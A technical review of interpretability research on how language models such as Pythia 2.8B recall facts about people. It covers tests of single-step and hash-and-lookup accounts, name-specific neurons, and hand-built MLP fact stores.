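The researchers combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames from the two-token athletes. For each athlete, the first term comes from his own name alone, the two middle terms from about 100 names each, and the last term from about 10,000 names. The calculation then had four steps:

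1. Measure each neuron's excess before and after its GELU. An increase means that the neuron itself has computed some of the AND, while an excess that was already there must come from earlier layers.
2. Count any negative excess before the GELU as zero, and keep only the neurons whose excess then increases. Many neurons started with a negative excess that the GELU reduced to almost nothing, and the team didn't want to count this as detecting a name.
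3. Multiply each increase by the neuron's direct effect on the sport score through L16H20, and add up the results.
4. Divide this sum by the total excess in the sport score that reaches the probe from these layers.

If the single-step account were right, the final ratio would be close to 1. The median across athletes was about 0.23, so for a typical athlete, only about 23% of the excess came from ANDs computed by the neurons that feed the readout. The sum from step 3 was correlated with the total but was generally much smaller. The team concluded that many of the neurons with a large direct effect build on ANDs that earlier MLPs have already computed.

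The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in this test. It takes differences of differences of differences, and they changed their minds several times about how to filter and combine the neurons. Their informal impression is that the result held up under other choices. Setting negative values to zero is also debatable, because a GELU dips slightly below zero and the model could use that dip to build an AND. Attempts to allow for this did not bring the ratio anywhere near 1.

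The same result makes the fixed-transformation variant unlikely. A fixed transformation of each token has zero excess, so it could not put an AND into a later neuron's input, apart from small effects of the normalisation before each MLP. If MLP 2 only did something like doubling the surname, the later neurons would still have to compute the ANDs themselves, and the ratio should again be close to 1.

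A looser version of the account, in which some neurons amplify the output of others, is harder to exclude. A neuron in layer 2 could recognise "Michael Jordan" and output "basketball" in a single step, and a neuron in layer 5 could then amplify that signal. The layer 5 neuron would fail the test because its input already contains an AND. The team found some neurons that amplify existing information about the sport, including one in layer 5 that responds to baseball players. The 23% result rules out a model in which every important neuron works alone, but it doesn't show what the earlier neurons compute.

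### Neurons that recognise pairs of words

Independent evidence from ordinary phrases supports the idea that shared neurons recognise combinations by voting. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons in Pythia models that respond to 21 compound words, such as "prime factors" and "social security". (Nanda also worked on the Google DeepMind study.) For each compound, they trained a classifier that used only a few neurons to distinguish it from word pairs that shared just one of its words.

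They found many single neurons that did this almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responded to "prime factors" and also to the beginning of "International Covenant". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have misunderstood what the neuron responds to.

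Several such neurons together can still identify one phrase. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer that respond to "social security" but mostly not to either word without the other. Each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the researchers observed. This works well for phrases and names because only one can end at any position, so the neurons never have to signal two at once.

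The weights provide a further hint. The AND gate above needs a negative bias, the −1, to stay off when only one token is present. In the researchers' idealised model of phrase recognition, neurons that share many phrases have large input weights and large negative biases. They found this combination much more pronounced in the first quarter of the layers of every Pythia model they examined.

This evidence suggests that early neurons can recognise token combinations by voting, but it doesn't show that the same neurons go on to supply facts, which the single-step account also requires. Another result from the same study counts against that account. Neurons that seemed to identify particular types of athlete turned out to respond to almost anything connected with the sport, including names, so they weren't identifying particular pairs of name tokens. The hockey neuron was an exception, as it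 seemed to respond to Canada.

More recent work confirms that early MLPs combine tokens, though it studied words rather than names. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token into two pieces, then compared the vector the model built from the pieces with the vector for the whole word. In pairs of words with the same second piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", transferring the output of layer 1's attention from a successfully combined word to a failed one closed 53% of the gap. In pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", transferring the attention output made almost no difference, but transferring the layer 1 MLP's output closed 53% of the gap. They concluded that attention brings in a signal from the first piece and the MLP combines it with the second, and they found the same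 two stages in twelve models from eight families.

They also argue that this MLP does not retrieve stored entries in an all-or-nothing way. When they scaled its output from zero to normal strength, the reconstruction improved smoothly, with no threshold. This is weak evidence against AND gates, because the sharp step in an AND gate lies between a neuron's input and its activation, and they scaled the layer's output when the neurons' activations were already set. Adding more of a fixed vector would usually have a gradual effect, however the layer produced it.

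### Neurons tied to one person or place

The best recent evidence for name-recognising neurons comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They wrote varied prompts about 200 well-known people and places and, for each, ranked every MLP neuron by how strongly and consistently it responded at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the names.

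The researchers tested whether the model's recall depended on these neurons by reversing the sign of their activations. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, reversing the sign similarly impaired recall of only the matching person or place.

They also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at that position to an average over many people and places, and activated a single neuron. The test used 109 questions that the model could answer given the real name. The answer's first token was among the model's top five predictions in 63.3% of cases with the right neuron active, compared with 1.8% with the average vector alone or with another entity's neuron.

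These neurons don't match the single-step account well, although at first sight they contradict the nine-fact test, because one neuron gave access to different facts about the same person. The Obama neuron was usually still the top one when the researchers misspelled or rephrased his name, so it depends on more than one particular pair of tokens. They found similar stability for acronyms and for place names in other languages. A single neuron was also often enough, whereas the voting version needs many. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to an identity that the rest of the model can use, which would leave the facts to later layers.

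Several features of the study probably make the effects look larger than they are. Reversing an activation not only removes it but also pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. The researchers also chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which they acknowledge can give optimistic results. They tested only two questions per entity and only famous entities, and a model may well have a neuron for Obama but process the name of a little-known baseball player quite differently. The causal effects were also weaker in the other six models, which included Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

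### Neurons tied to a fact or a relation

An older line of research looked for the neurons behind individual facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a model that fills in a missing word. They scored each neuron by raising its activation step by step from zero to its actual value w̄ and adding up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

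score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

They then kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact and called them knowledge neurons. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations.

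The team adjusted its threshold until the average fell between two and five neurons per fact, so the resulting average of about four is little evidence of how BERT stores facts. The low overlap doesn't confirm Google DeepMind's nine-fact result either, because it covers pairs of facts in general, whereas the single-step account concerns two facts about the same person. Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons at the position of the missing answer and found most of them in the top layers, so they were looking at the end of recall, long after the model had to recognise the name.

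Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". They also measured how concentrated these patterns were, and the results fell within the same range as for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but often precedes plural nouns. They take this as a sign that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and call the knowledge neuron thesis "at best, an oversimplification".

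They also found that editing these neurons rarely changed the model's answer. In the grammar tests, it changed at most 5.2% of predictions. For facts, they cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset. These results are a serious problem for the claim that a few neurons contain a fact, but not for the voting version of the single-step account. In the estimate above, with n = 30, about 1,000 neurons would vote on each athlete, so silencing four of them should hardly matter.

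Niu and colleagues raise another objection that applies to any lookup based on names. They used the editing method ROME to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After a similar edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" and a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that the MLP weights store patterns of words rather than knowledge. These failures are unsurprising whether a model looks up a sport in one step or several, because a store that uses the tokens of "Canada" as its key has no entry for Canada under "Rome".

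Other neurons seem to respond to the relation rather than the subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, ranked the neurons of Llama 2 7B and 13B by how well their activity distinguished prompts about one relation, such as a company's chief executive, from prompts about others. For each of 12 relations, they switched off the top 3,000 neurons and tested the model on 50 facts about subjects they had not used to find those neurons. Accuracy fell for most relations, but switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Most of the relation neurons were in the middle layers, so they belong to a different part of the process from the early lookup of a name.

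Liu and colleagues' results also show that testing small groups of neurons separately can be misleading. In the 7B model, 103 answers were right with the top 1,000 neurons switched off but wrong with the top 3,000 switched off. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, just 25 of the 103 went wrong. The other 78 went wrong only when both groups were off. If Pythia's name lookup is similarly redundant, removing its neurons one at a time would make many of them look less important than they are.

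## Do early layers give each name a random code before later layers look it up?

Some early layers of Pythia 2.8B detect combinations of first name and surname before later neurons supply the person's sport. The hash-and-lookup account holds that these early layers produce a nearly random code for each name. In December 2023, Google DeepMind tested this account and rejected its strong form. The tests did not rule out a weaker form, partly because almost any result would have been consistent with it.

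### Why a sum of two tokens is hard to look up

A neuron that receives a plain sum of two token vectors can't respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, because the real pair and the swapped pair have the same total. Only an earlier non-linear step can change that. (Pythia rescales each vector before it enters an MLP, which makes the equality approximate.)

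The difficulty grows with the number of names. The simplest lookup neuron for basketball would use the sum of all the basketball players' vectors as its input weights. If every token vector has length one and is at right angles to the others, and the constant is left out, the neuron's input for any name is

z(name) = basketball players with that first name + basketball players with that surname

Suppose 20 basketball players are called Michael, and no other player shares either of Tim Duncan's names. A baseball player called Michael would then score at least 20, while Duncan would score 2. The neuron measures how common the tokens in a person's name are among basketball players, which is a poor guide to whether that person is one.

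If each full name had its own vector, at right angles to all the others, the same neuron would score 1 for every basketball player and 0 for everyone else. The hashing stage is supposed to bring the names closer to this ideal.

### How a non-linear step can separate the names

A small example, which is this report's own, shows how this can work without storing any facts in the hashing step. Let the vectors for "Michael", "Tim", "Jordan" and "Duncan" each have length one and be at right angles to each other, and let each name be the sum of its two tokens. A memory stores the value +1 for the two real players and −1 for the two swapped names. To retrieve a value, it compares the query with every stored name and adds up the stored values, weighted by similarity. For the query "Michael Jordan", this gives:

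| Stored name | Stored value | Inner product with the query | Squared inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| Tim Duncan | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Jordan | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 2 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0 | 4 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 2 |

The total is zero for all four names with plain inner products, so the memory can't distinguish real players from swapped names. Squaring the inner products makes the total 2 for each real player and −2 for each swapped name.

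To see why squaring helps, let f be 1 if two names have the same first name and 0 otherwise, and let s do the same for the surname. Their inner product is f + s, and

(f + s)² = f + s + 2fs

The terms f and s are the ones that cancelled before. The new term, fs, is 1 only if both tokens match, so it is an AND.

Squaring the similarity has the same effect as giving each name a longer code, made of the products of every pair of entries in its original vector, because the inner product of two of these codes is the square of the original inner product. The cosine similarity between two names that share a token falls from a half to a quarter. Every name gets its code by the same rule, including made-up names, and only the stored values depend on who plays basketball.

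### What the account predicts

Google DeepMind's researchers expected even a randomly initialised MLP to be decent at hashing, since the aim is only to drown out the existing structure. Knowledge about athletes enters in the lookup. This leads to three predictions:

- The hashing layers should treat known and unknown names alike.
- Nothing about an athlete's sport should be readable until the lookup begins. The account also weakly suggests that hashing and lookup take place in separate layers.
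- Different facts about a person can depend on different neurons. One neuron could respond to the codes of all basketball players, and another to the codes of everyone who plays for a Chicago team.

The low correlations in the test of nine facts about Michael Jordan fit the last prediction, though shared neurons could also have produced some of them. The prediction also only describes what the account allows, so finding shared neurons would not have refuted it.

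A code for a name also can't distinguish two people who share that name. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) guess in *Fact Finding*, the overview of the athlete study, that the model either ignores the less famous person or retrieves a mixture of facts and later uses the context to sort them out. They expect the problem to affect only a small fraction of cases.

### The sport becomes readable gradually

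To look for a boundary between hashing and lookup, the team trained a linear probe after each layer of the reduced model and tested it on athletes left out of the training set. Testing on new athletes was essential because, with at most 1,200 training athletes and 2,560 numbers per vector, a probe could fit the training set perfectly even if every code were random. What a probe learns from random codes doesn't carry over to new athletes, so accuracy on the test athletes should stay low through the hashing layers and rise sharply at the lookup.

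The probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly. It was about 50% on the plain sum of the tokens, compared with 33% for guessing, probably because some names contain a token that reveals the sport. Accuracy improved through MLPs 2 to 4, which were supposed to be the hashing layers, and jumped between layers 4 and 5. The researchers repeated the test with ten random splits of the athletes because the small dataset made the results noisy. They saw a similar pattern when they measured loss and when they trained probes on the full model.

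The initial 50% accuracy is consistent with the hashing hypothesis. Each MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the original tokens remain there unless a layer cancels them out, and a pure hash would leave the accuracy at about 50%. The improvement through layers 2 to 4 is evidence against the hypothesis, because it means those layers already add information about the sport. The team concluded that the early layers can't be doing pure hashing that ignores which names are real.

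This result rules out a clean division between hashing layers and lookup layers, but the same layer could still do both as separate steps. Some neurons in MLP 3 could look up codes that MLP 2 produced, while others produce codes for MLP 4. The sport would then become readable gradually, even though each fact was hashed before being looked up.

A smooth rise would also fit the idea that each layer looks up the sport independently and adds its own contribution, but the neurons rely on ANDs from earlier layers, which is evidence against that idea.

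The jump at layer 5 suggests some specialisation in lookup. A single neuron that responds to baseball players explains part of the jump, but the researchers say it doesn't explain all of it. A sharper version of the test would leave out athletes whose surnames alone reveal their sport. The probe's accuracy should then start near 33%, and any improvement in the early layers would be easier to attribute to recognising the whole name.

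### Known names produce larger outputs

The team tested whether the early layers distinguish real athletes from invented ones by combining every single-token first name in the dataset with every single-token surname. They then compared the length of each MLP's output vector for known names and for the other combinations. Known names had noticeably longer vectors. Some of the supposedly unknown combinations must belong to real people, but the researchers checked a few with Google and didn't expect this to affect the result much.

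The difference was already present in MLP 1. This surprised the researchers, because averaging out that layer has little effect on which sport the reduced model picks. MLP 1 does seem to help later attention heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, and therefore whether to extract a sport.

The longer vectors contradict the idea of a hash that treats every name the same way, but Nanda and colleagues call this weak evidence against hashing in general. A model might have a more efficient way to hash names that come up often, just as a program might save the results of frequent calculations. That would still be a hash, although known and unknown names would produce different outputs.

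The comparison also doesn't hold the tokens constant, because common first names are overrepresented among the known names. With about 100 surnames to choose from, a first name shared by ten athletes appears in ten known names and about 90 unknown ones, while a first name that belongs to one athlete appears in one known name and about 99 unknown ones. If common first names happened to produce longer vectors, known names would too, on average, even if the MLPs recognised no complete name. Comparing Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan would avoid this problem, because both pairs contain the same tokens.

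Yona and colleagues linked neurons in Qwen2.5-7B to particular people and places, which is stronger evidence that early layers can recognise known names. We wouldn't expect a pure hash to contain an Obama neuron, especially one that also responds to misspellings of his name, since a hash should give a misspelling an unrelated code. Reversing the linked neuron's activation selectively impaired recall for 56 of the 82 places, but only 26 of the 48 people.

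Their list also shows the same top neuron for "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", for "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", and for "Japan" and "Empire of Japan". The researchers measured activations at the last token of each name, which is the same or nearly the same within each pair, so these neurons may respond mostly to that token. The names in each pair are related in meaning, which could also explain the overlap. "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different top neurons, as they would need to in a system that separates whole names.

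None of this shows that Pythia has similar neurons for the athletes. Models could have dedicated neurons only for very famous names and use a more code-like system for the rest.

### How far the layers separate names that share a token

The most direct evidence for hashing comes from testing the equality that makes plain sums hard to look up. Swapping the surnames of two known names, A and B (such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan), gives C and D (Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan). If an MLP's output were a sum of one vector per token, the outputs for the four names would form a parallelogram, so the midpoint between the outputs for A and B would be the same as the midpoint for C and D.

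The researchers measured the distance between the two midpoints. To judge whether it was large, they divided it by the distance they got when they replaced C and D with two arbitrary unknown names, C′ and D′:

score = |M(A) + M(B) − M(C) − M(D)| ÷ |M(A) + M(B) − M(C′) − M(D′)|

Here M is the MLP's output, and the factors of one half cancel. A score of 0 means the output is an exact sum. A score near 1 means Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are no closer to the real players than other unknown names are, even though their names are made of the same tokens as the real players' names.

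Most of the MLPs scored 60% to 70% on this measure. The residual stream, which starts as an exact sum in the reduced model, reached about 30% after layer 2 and about 50% after layer 6.

MLPs are non-linear, so some departure from a sum is inevitable. To measure how much, the researchers randomly shuffled the MLP weights and biases and ran the model again. The scores fell to between 20% and 40%, which the researchers took as a sign that the trained model uses its MLPs to break the linear structure of names more than non-linearity alone would.

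These percentages are easy to misread, because distances don't add up in the way that shares do. Suppose that an MLP's output consists of a part that is a sum over tokens and a part that is specific to the pair, and that different tokens and pairs have unrelated effects. By this report's own calculation, the squared score is then the share of the variation between names that is specific to the pair:

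score² = pair-specific variation ÷ total variation

The table shows the measured scores converted under this assumption. For comparison, it also shows calculated values for the squared-similarity code from the earlier example and for a very wide ReLU layer with random weights and no biases.

| What produces the vectors | Score | Share of variation specific to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum of two token vectors | 0% | 0% |
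| Pythia's MLPs with shuffled weights | 20–40% | 4–16% |
| Random ReLU layer (calculated) | 38% | 15% |
| Most of Pythia's MLPs 2 to 6 | 60–70% | 36–49% |
| Squared-similarity code (calculated) | 71% | 50% |
| Residual stream after layer 2 | about 30% | about 9% |
| Residual stream after layer 6 | about 50% | about 25% |

The trained MLPs separate names far more than random ones do, and almost as much as squaring the similarity would. (Many other functions could produce the same score, so this doesn't mean that the MLPs compute squares.) But more than half of the variation in their outputs comes from the individual tokens. In the residual stream after layer 6, the individual tokens account for about three-quarters of the variation. If first names and surnames contribute equally, two athletes with the same surname would have a correlation of almost 0.4 there, compared with 0.5 for the plain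 sum and an expected value close to zero for hashed codes.

The vectors as a whole are therefore not hashes in the strict sense. But if the pair-specific part lies in different directions from the tokens, a later neuron's input weights can pick out only that part.

When the researchers repeated the test with unknown names in place of A and B, the results did not change significantly. The MLPs break the linear structure of unknown names about as much as that of known ones, as hashing predicts. But the single-step account predicts a similar result, because its AND neurons also break linear structure and respond to many unintended combinations as well as to real names. The test shows that the early MLPs combine tokens non-linearly for names in general, but what later layers do with the result remains unknown from this test.

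The team thinks the finding matters beyond factual recall. If MLPs routinely mix features that started out separate, interference between features should build up over the layers. A layer might also represent combinations that the model never uses. Other researchers have found features such as "the word 'the' in a mathematical text", which a non-linear layer could produce simply because its input contains both parts.

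The vector at a name's last token may not represent the full name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could reproduce a three-token name from that vector alone. The best result, from layer 9 of the model Phi-2, was 19% of names reproduced exactly, and the paper concludes that models don't generally store the entire name in its last token. This is a reason for caution about assuming that each name has one complete code, but it isn't a direct test of hashing, because a hash can identify a name without being easy to turn back into its tokens.

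### The baseball neuron

If there is a lookup stage, it should contain neurons that respond to players of one sport. The clearest example is L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5), which the team calls the baseball neuron. Its activation distinguishes baseball players from other athletes with an AUC of 89.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen baseball player activates it more strongly than a randomly chosen player of another sport 89.3% of the time. Chance would be 50%.

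The neuron also directly affects the answer through head L16H20, raising the score for baseball and lowering the score for football. Replacing its activation with the average increased the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. If loss is the average negative log probability, as is usual, the typical probability of "baseball" fell from about 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 57%.

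This is a large effect for one neuron out of about 51,000, but the model usually still gets the answer right without it. In news articles, the neuron responded to baseball and to some other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of Google DeepMind's study suggested that "goal" might be a sign that the sport is not American football, which would fit with the neuron lowering the score for football.

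The hashing account depends on whether the neuron looks up each player's individual code or amplifies a baseball signal that earlier layers have already produced. To test this, the researchers compared the neuron's input weights with three directions: its own output weights (cosine similarity 0.456), the direction that raises the baseball score through L16H20 (0.22), and the direction that raises baseball relative to the other sports (0.184). Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the neuron partly amplifies an existing signal.

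They then removed all three directions from the input weights. The AUC fell only to 83%, from a starting value of 88.7% in this comparison, so the neuron does more than amplify the baseball signal in its final form. But earlier layers might first represent baseball along some other direction, and removing these three would leave that signal in place.

Even an ideal lookup neuron wouldn't perfectly separate baseball players from other athletes. Suppose there are 500 baseball players, each athlete's code is a random unit vector with 2,560 entries, and the neuron's input weights are the sum of the baseball players' codes. Baseball players would score 1 on average and other athletes 0, with a standard deviation of √(500/2,560) ≈ 0.44 from chance overlaps between codes. This gives an AUC of about 95%. One lookup neuron could plausibly achieve the measured 89%, but a neuron that amplified a noisy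 baseball signal could also reach it.

### A test that could not separate lookup from amplification

The team tried to settle the question by removing from each athlete's vector everything it shares with other athletes' vectors. If Michael Jordan's vector contains information that identifies only him, and the model uses it to retrieve "basketball", that information should remain. A general "plays baseball" signal should disappear, because other baseball players have it too.

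For each athlete, the researchers took the vector before the baseball neuron and kept only the part at right angles to the vectors of the roughly 1,500 other athletes. This removed about 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. Applying the baseball neuron to what was left gave an AUC of about 60%, much lower than before but clearly above chance. At first this excited one of the researchers, because the neuron seemed to detect baseball players from information unique to each of them.

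The procedure doesn't remove everything the athletes share. Suppose each baseball player's vector is the same baseball direction plus a lot of random noise. No vector points exactly along the baseball direction, and the space spanned by 1,500 of them may not contain all of it. Some of the shared signal remains, and the neuron can detect it without any information about individual players.

By this report's own estimate, about a quarter of the squared length of the baseball direction survives the procedure, and the neuron's AUC falls from 89% to about 73%. The estimate assumes 500 baseball players and 1,000 other athletes, noise of equal strength in all 2,560 directions, and a neuron that reads only the shared baseball direction. The signal strength is set to give the starting AUC of 89%. Pure amplification could therefore produce an even higher AUC than the 60% the team measured. Real vectors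 have a more complicated structure, so the estimate doesn't show that the neuron only amplifies, but it confirms that an AUC above 50% is not evidence of lookup.

### Strong and partial hashing

In the strong form of the account, the early layers only hash names, whether or not the names are real. The probe's gradual improvement and the difference between known and unknown names both contradict this. The researchers say they never expected the strong form to be exactly true, because it would be an odd result of training.

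Training changes weights in every layer to reduce the model's errors on its training text. Michael Jordan's name occurs many times in this text, while an invented name such as Tim Jordan may never occur. Even if the early layers began as a perfect hash, further training would adjust them to suit the names that do occur. It could make the codes of known athletes longer, so that they stand out from everything else in the residual stream, and move them further apart, so that they interfere less with each other. Training doesn't optimize the codes of names outside the training text in this way. Nanda and colleagues add that parameters used only for hashing would be partly wasted, since they could also store some knowledge.

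The residual stream makes a strict separation even less likely. Head L16H20 can read MLP 2's output directly, without MLPs 3 to 6 processing it first. If a neuron in MLP 2 happens to raise the baseball score for a few baseball players, training can strengthen that contribution immediately. So the early layers of almost any trained model should contain some information about the sport, whatever the main mechanism is.

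In the partial form, the model mostly hashes and then looks up, but the early layers also produce some readable information about the sport, which later layers strongly reinforce. The team finds that its evidence broadly supports this version, but describes it as extremely hard to falsify. The partial form allows the probe to improve in the early layers, as long as the improvement isn't too large, and it allows known names to produce larger outputs. It also sets no threshold for how much hashing must contribute to count as the main mechanism.

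In a more demanding test, researchers could take the vector after layer 4, remove every direction from which a linear probe can read the sport, and run the remaining layers on what is left. If MLPs 5 and 6 still recovered the sport for most athletes, they would have to be using something other than the readable signal, such as a code for the name. If accuracy collapsed, the later layers would mostly be amplifying that signal, which would count against even the partial form of the hashing hypothesis. Even if the layers did recover the sport, they might not be using a code for the name, because the sport might remain in the vector in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

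The question also matters in practice. In a comment on the study, the researcher Lawrence Chan described hash-and-lookup as the worst case for interpretability, because a random code contains no meaningful features to discover. Under the partial form of the hypothesis, the early layers would contain at least one meaningful feature, a weak version of the answer.

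## How many facts can an MLP built by hand store?

Experiments on Pythia 2.8B can show that a proposed mechanism fits the model badly, but not how many facts the mechanism could store. To find out, researchers have calculated an MLP's weights directly from a list of facts, without training, and counted how many facts it could store. If the hand-built MLP needs far more weights than a trained one to store the same facts, the trained one must be using a more efficient mechanism. If they need a similar number, the proposed mechanism is a plausible explanation, although a trained model could still work differently.

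The best recent construction needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same number of facts. It also combines hashing and lookup in a single layer, so the single-step and hashing hypotheses don't differ simply in how many layers they need.

### What counts as storing a fact

In this research, each subject has a key vector and each possible answer has a value vector. An MLP stores a fact if its output for the subject's key has a larger dot product with the right answer's value than with any other value. Language models also rank possible next tokens by dot product. The margin is the difference between the right answer's dot product and another answer's.

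A counting argument gives the minimum size of any such store. With F subjects and V possible answers, there are V^F different sets of facts. An MLP with W parameters of b bits each has only 2^(bW) possible settings. To be able to hold any set of facts, it therefore needs

W ≥ F log₂V ÷ b

If the number of possible answers grows along with the number of facts, this minimum grows in proportion to F log F, written Θ(F log F).

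The 1,500 athletes are far below this limit. Storing which of three sports each one plays takes about 2,400 bits, while a single MLP layer in Pythia has 52 million weights. Even a very inefficient mechanism could store these sports, so capacity matters only because the same weights have to store everything else the model has learned.

### A neuron for every subject and answer

The most literal store has separate neurons for each combination of subject and answer. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) use this design in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* to keep the store simple and fixed while they study how attention learns to query it.

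In one of their examples, Jack was born in Boston and Bob was born in Chicago. The neuron for Jack and Boston has input weights equal to the vector for "Jack" plus the vector for "was born in", and its output is the vector for "Boston". Each neuron squares its input, so when the model receives "Jack" and "was born in", this neuron computes (1 + 1)² = 4. Chicago gets 1 from the neuron for Jack and Chicago, which matches only "Jack", and 1 from the neuron for Bob and Chicago, which matches only "was born in". Boston therefore scores 4 and Chicago scores 2. Without the square, both cities would score 2, for the same reason that a linear score can't distinguish real names from swapped ones.

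Two more neurons for each pair allow the layer to recover a missing relation or subject. With 10,000 subjects and 10,000 answers, that comes to 300 million neurons. The construction also requires all embeddings to be at right angles and each relation to be one-to-one. The one-to-one requirement rules out facts about which sport a person plays. If the layer stored 500 baseball players, each would add a point for baseball to every query about a sport, and the layer would usually return the most common sport.

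Even a leaner design with one neuron per fact would be wasteful. MLP layers 2 to 6 of Pythia have 51,200 neurons, so this design could store 51,200 facts in them. But those layers have 262 million weights. If each weight held just one bit, and each fact had about 1,000 possible answers, the counting limit would be 26 million facts. An efficient store therefore has to share neurons between facts, which is already an assumption of the single-step account.

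### A store with random input weights

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more efficient design. ("Hebbian memory" is another name for a linear associative memory.) The design uses a gated MLP, the type found in LLaMA and Qwen models, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies their results. It omits the activation function that gated MLPs usually apply to one of the two results.

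The simplest version takes four steps:

1. Fill two matrices, A and G, with random numbers from a normal distribution. Each has m rows, one per neuron.
2. Compute the features of each key k as φ(k) = (Ak) ⊙ (Gk), where ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry.
3. Set the output matrix to B = (1/F) Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ, the average of the outer products of each value with its key's features.
4. For any input x, return Bφ(x).

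The facts enter only in the third step, and nothing requires gradient descent. Multiplying out the last step gives

MLP(x) = (1/F) Σᵢ vᵢ (φ(kᵢ) · φ(x))

The layer therefore returns a mixture of all the stored values, weighted by how similar each key's features are to those of the input.

These random features approximate the squared similarity that can separate names with shared tokens. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, a and g. The entries of a are independent, so the average of (a · k)(a · x) over many random draws is k · x, and the same is true of (g · k)(g · x). Since a and g are independent, the average of the product of these two expressions is (k · x)². One neuron gives a very noisy estimate of this number, but the error of the whole layer shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

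For Michael Jordan, a single neuron computes

(a_Michael + a_Jordan)(g_Michael + g_Jordan)

where a_Michael is the neuron's response to "Michael" through its first set of weights, and so on. Multiplied out, this has four terms. Two depend on only one of the tokens, and the other two, a_Michael g_Jordan and a_Jordan g_Michael, depend on the pair. The four terms are typically of equal size, so half of the variation between names is specific to the pair, even though the neuron has no information about which names are real.

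### How many facts the random layer can hold

Retrieval fails when the unwanted values drown out the right one. After rescaling, the right value comes back with a strength of about 1. Each of the other facts contributes its own value with a random weight of about 1/√m, and that value typically overlaps with the right one by about 1/√d, where d is the length of the vectors. These contributions have random signs, so F of them add up to about √(F/md). Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest margin is at least

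1 − C√(F log F ÷ md)

where C is a constant. The extra logarithm is there because every fact has to beat every rival, so the unluckiest cases count. The margin is positive if md is larger than C²F log F. The layer has 3md weights, so the number it needs grows as Θ(F log F), the same rate as the counting limit.

This result requires the keys and values to be random directions, spread evenly and chosen independently, and the layer to be no wider than about d²/log F neurons. The layer needs more parameters if the keys or the values are clustered, or if the facts that a query activates by mistake are the ones with the most confusable answers. The proof also treats weights as exact real numbers. With finite precision, each weight needs about log d bits, so the store reaches the minimum rate in parameters but exceeds the minimum number of bits by a logarithmic factor.

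To measure the actual cost, the researchers searched for the narrowest layer that stored every fact in a random set. Their vectors had 64 to 128 entries, and the largest set had 16,384 facts. They tested the plain design and two improved versions:

- The whitened version corrects the output weights for features that tend to vary together. The researchers believe it is the first MLP built from a formula to reach the F log F rate in experiments.
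- The data-dependent version also adjusts G and then A to fit the facts, using a least-squares calculation for each, before it applies the same correction.

The data-dependent version was the most efficient, and the gap of 6 to 10 times between hand-built and trained MLPs is for this version. An earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues (2024) needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the data-dependent version.

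In the most efficient version, the input weights depend on the facts, so it is no longer a pure hash. In the plain version, two-thirds of the weights are random and contain no facts. This supports the objection that a trained model would waste capacity by using parameters only for hashing.

### Why the number of layers doesn't separate the accounts

In the plain version, the input weights hash the name and the output weights look up the code. A single layer can do both steps, which Google DeepMind's hash-and-lookup account puts in different layers. As in the single-step account, the layer's neurons work directly from the tokens, without an earlier MLP.

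In the random layer, every AND that reaches the output comes from the neurons that write the output. Google DeepMind's non-linear excess test put the share from such neurons at only about 23% in Pythia, so the test is evidence against one-layer hashing as well as single-step recognition.

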